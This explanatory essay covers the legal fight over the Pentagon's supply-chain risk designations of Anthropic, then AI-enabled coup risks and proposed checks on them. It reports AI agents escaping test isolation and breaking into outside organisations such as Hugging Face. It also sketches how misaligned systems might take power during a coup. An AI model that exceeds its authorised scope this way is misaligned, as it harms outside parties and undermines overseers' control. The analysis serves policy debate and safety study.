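Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each designation. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on four of its five claims on 27 August. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

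The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court accepted Judge Lin's view that the law in her case requires malicious intent, but held that the law in its own case doesn't. Under that law, Hegseth's reasonable fear of a security risk was enough. The dissenting judge thought both laws require malicious intent.

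The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. At the May hearing, two of the judges had also worried about the technology's unpredictability, and one had called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

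By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited the refusals, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

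Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

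### What each side obtained

| Aim | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon: use Claude for any lawful purpose | Not achieved |
| Pentagon: remove Claude from its systems | Achieved about a month late |
| Pentagon: keep Claude out of contractors' work for it | Upheld on appeal; a rehearing is possible |
| Pentagon: stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Ruled unlawful in August |
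| Anthropic: keep its limits on use | Achieved |
| Anthropic: keep its work for the armed forces | Lost |
| Anthropic: overturn both designations | One overturned |

By Dahl's measure, each side had almost no influence over the other on the main question. Anthropic didn't change its terms despite the threat, and the Pentagon still didn't accept them.

The government's threat was weak partly because Anthropic had many other customers. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its Pentagon contract was worth less than 0.3% of that. The ban on doing business with any defence contractor put far more money at risk, and Anthropic says the dispute cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The result would probably have been different if the company had depended on military sales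 or the country had lacked independent courts.

Anthropic's leverage came mainly from the time it took to replace Claude, about seven months. Anthropic never tested this leverage by cutting off the armed forces during the war. The government required Anthropic to keep supplying a product that the government itself called a security risk. This was awkward for the government in court, but it got what it needed until replacements were ready.

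The companies that supplied those replacements also limit how the military can use their models. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had rejected from Anthropic. But the two companies' contracts may differ in their wording and in who decides whether a use breaks the rules.

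The Pentagon also describes Anthropic's limits more broadly than Anthropic does. Emil Michael, who heads the Pentagon's research, said on 20 November that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

The dispute was about both what Claude should do and who should have the final say. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology is a risk even if it means well. The argument is serious because nobody elected Anthropic's managers. But the same reasoning would leave a company unable to refuse a government that was abusing its power.

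### When AI systems exceed their instructions

An AI lead gives its holder little control if the systems don't do what the holder wants. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) cites a late-2026 AFP report that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all described models acting on their own in unforeseen or forbidden ways during tests. Some models reached the internet and got into websites, without major consequences so far.

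The largest known case was in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September OpenAI shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

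Trying to avoid such failures can use up part of a lead. Anthropic said that until at least January it would spend six more weeks preparing each new model, although Amodei said no incident at the company had prompted this. Dima reports that Anthropic puts its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to twelve months. One six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that, and Anthropic's American competitors are closer.

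These incidents would worry anyone planning a coup. If each of 3,000 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the plot, the chance that at least one would do so is about 95%. The plotter would also have to trust the machines completely. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that using AI to seize a country makes it much easier for misaligned systems, meaning those with aims of their own, to take power instead. The plotter couldn't easily use people to control the AI while also using the AI to overcome those people.

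But the incidents don't show that the systems would refuse to help with a coup. A model that ignores its limits to finish a task may also ignore a rule against helping. The incidents also happened in tests that encouraged or allowed hacking, so they are weak evidence about how models would behave in an army. A plotter might wait for more reliable systems, or act too soon and fail or lose control.

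### From one country to the rest of the world

A lead in AI far too small to subdue a foreign rival might be enough to seize power at home. China has nuclear weapons, a large army and AI models only months behind the best, while an American court or congressional committee has none of these and relies on soldiers and officials to respect its decisions. Someone who already controls part of the government is also inside its defences and doesn't have to fear nuclear retaliation for a coup.

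Someone who seized the American government would have much more power to use abroad, because he would control its nuclear arsenal, its intelligence agencies and its authority over the companies with most of the best chips and models. He might also be willing to do things that a democracy would not, because he wouldn't need voters or obedient officers. Such political will is part of Pimpale's test for a decisive strategic advantage.

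Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in France in November 1799 with a few thousand troops and some allies in the government. The coup gave him the resources of Europe's most powerful land state, and by 1812 he dominated most of the continent, which he could never have done with those troops alone. Other states eventually combined to defeat him.

A coup could also reduce the lead that made it possible. Scientists might leave, allies might stop supplying equipment, and a ruler who trusted nobody might drive out the people best able to improve his AI. Other nuclear powers could still refuse his demands, and might be more willing to sabotage a dictator's data centres than an elected government's. So control of the leading country would not guarantee control of other countries, but it could make one person's decisions much more dangerous to them.

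### Proposed checks and their weaknesses

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their strongest systems with several parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. If the legislature, the courts and competing agencies had models as good as the president's, they would be more likely to notice a plot and respond to it. The main objection is that every additional user adds an opportunity for theft or misuse, especially of models that can hack. Companies could reduce this risk by giving some users only the abilities they need for oversight. Equal access to a model would also help little if one side had far more computing power to run it.

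Independent auditors could search for hidden loyalties and check who has been giving instructions to a company's most powerful systems. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported annual independent audits and "effective shutdown controls", according to Broadband Breakfast. But a company may train several models between annual audits, and an auditor who can't examine training data or internal workings may miss a well-hidden loyalty. Auditors also need protection from the company that pays them and from a government that wants a particular answer.

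If a single official controlled a technical kill switch for AI systems, that official could also use it to disable systems their opponents relied on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, calls such switches redundant.

A government could also buy AI for important tasks from several independent suppliers, which Davidson and colleagues recommend. One company's hidden loyalty would then affect only some of the army's machines. The Pentagon has moved in this direction by signing contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. But this also makes it easier to find a company that will agree to an abusive request. If each of four suppliers had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would accept is

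1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

Developers could restore some of the old check by training AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as *Law-Following AI* (2025) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposes. Copies of such a model would refuse together, which could make them a more dependable obstacle than 20 human commanders. But a model may not be able to tell whether an order is legal, particularly if government lawyers have approved it and the facts are secret. Refusals can also endanger soldiers, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Claude partly for that reason. Armed forces may therefore prefer to buy models that refuse fewer orders.

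Congress could decide which orders military AI must refuse, so that neither a company nor the president would set the limits alone. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses. Such a law would give suppliers a clear reason to refuse a forbidden request and stop a competitor from winning the contract by accepting it. But a president who controlled the armed forces could order them to ignore the law, which would then hold only if soldiers, officials or the AI systems refused.
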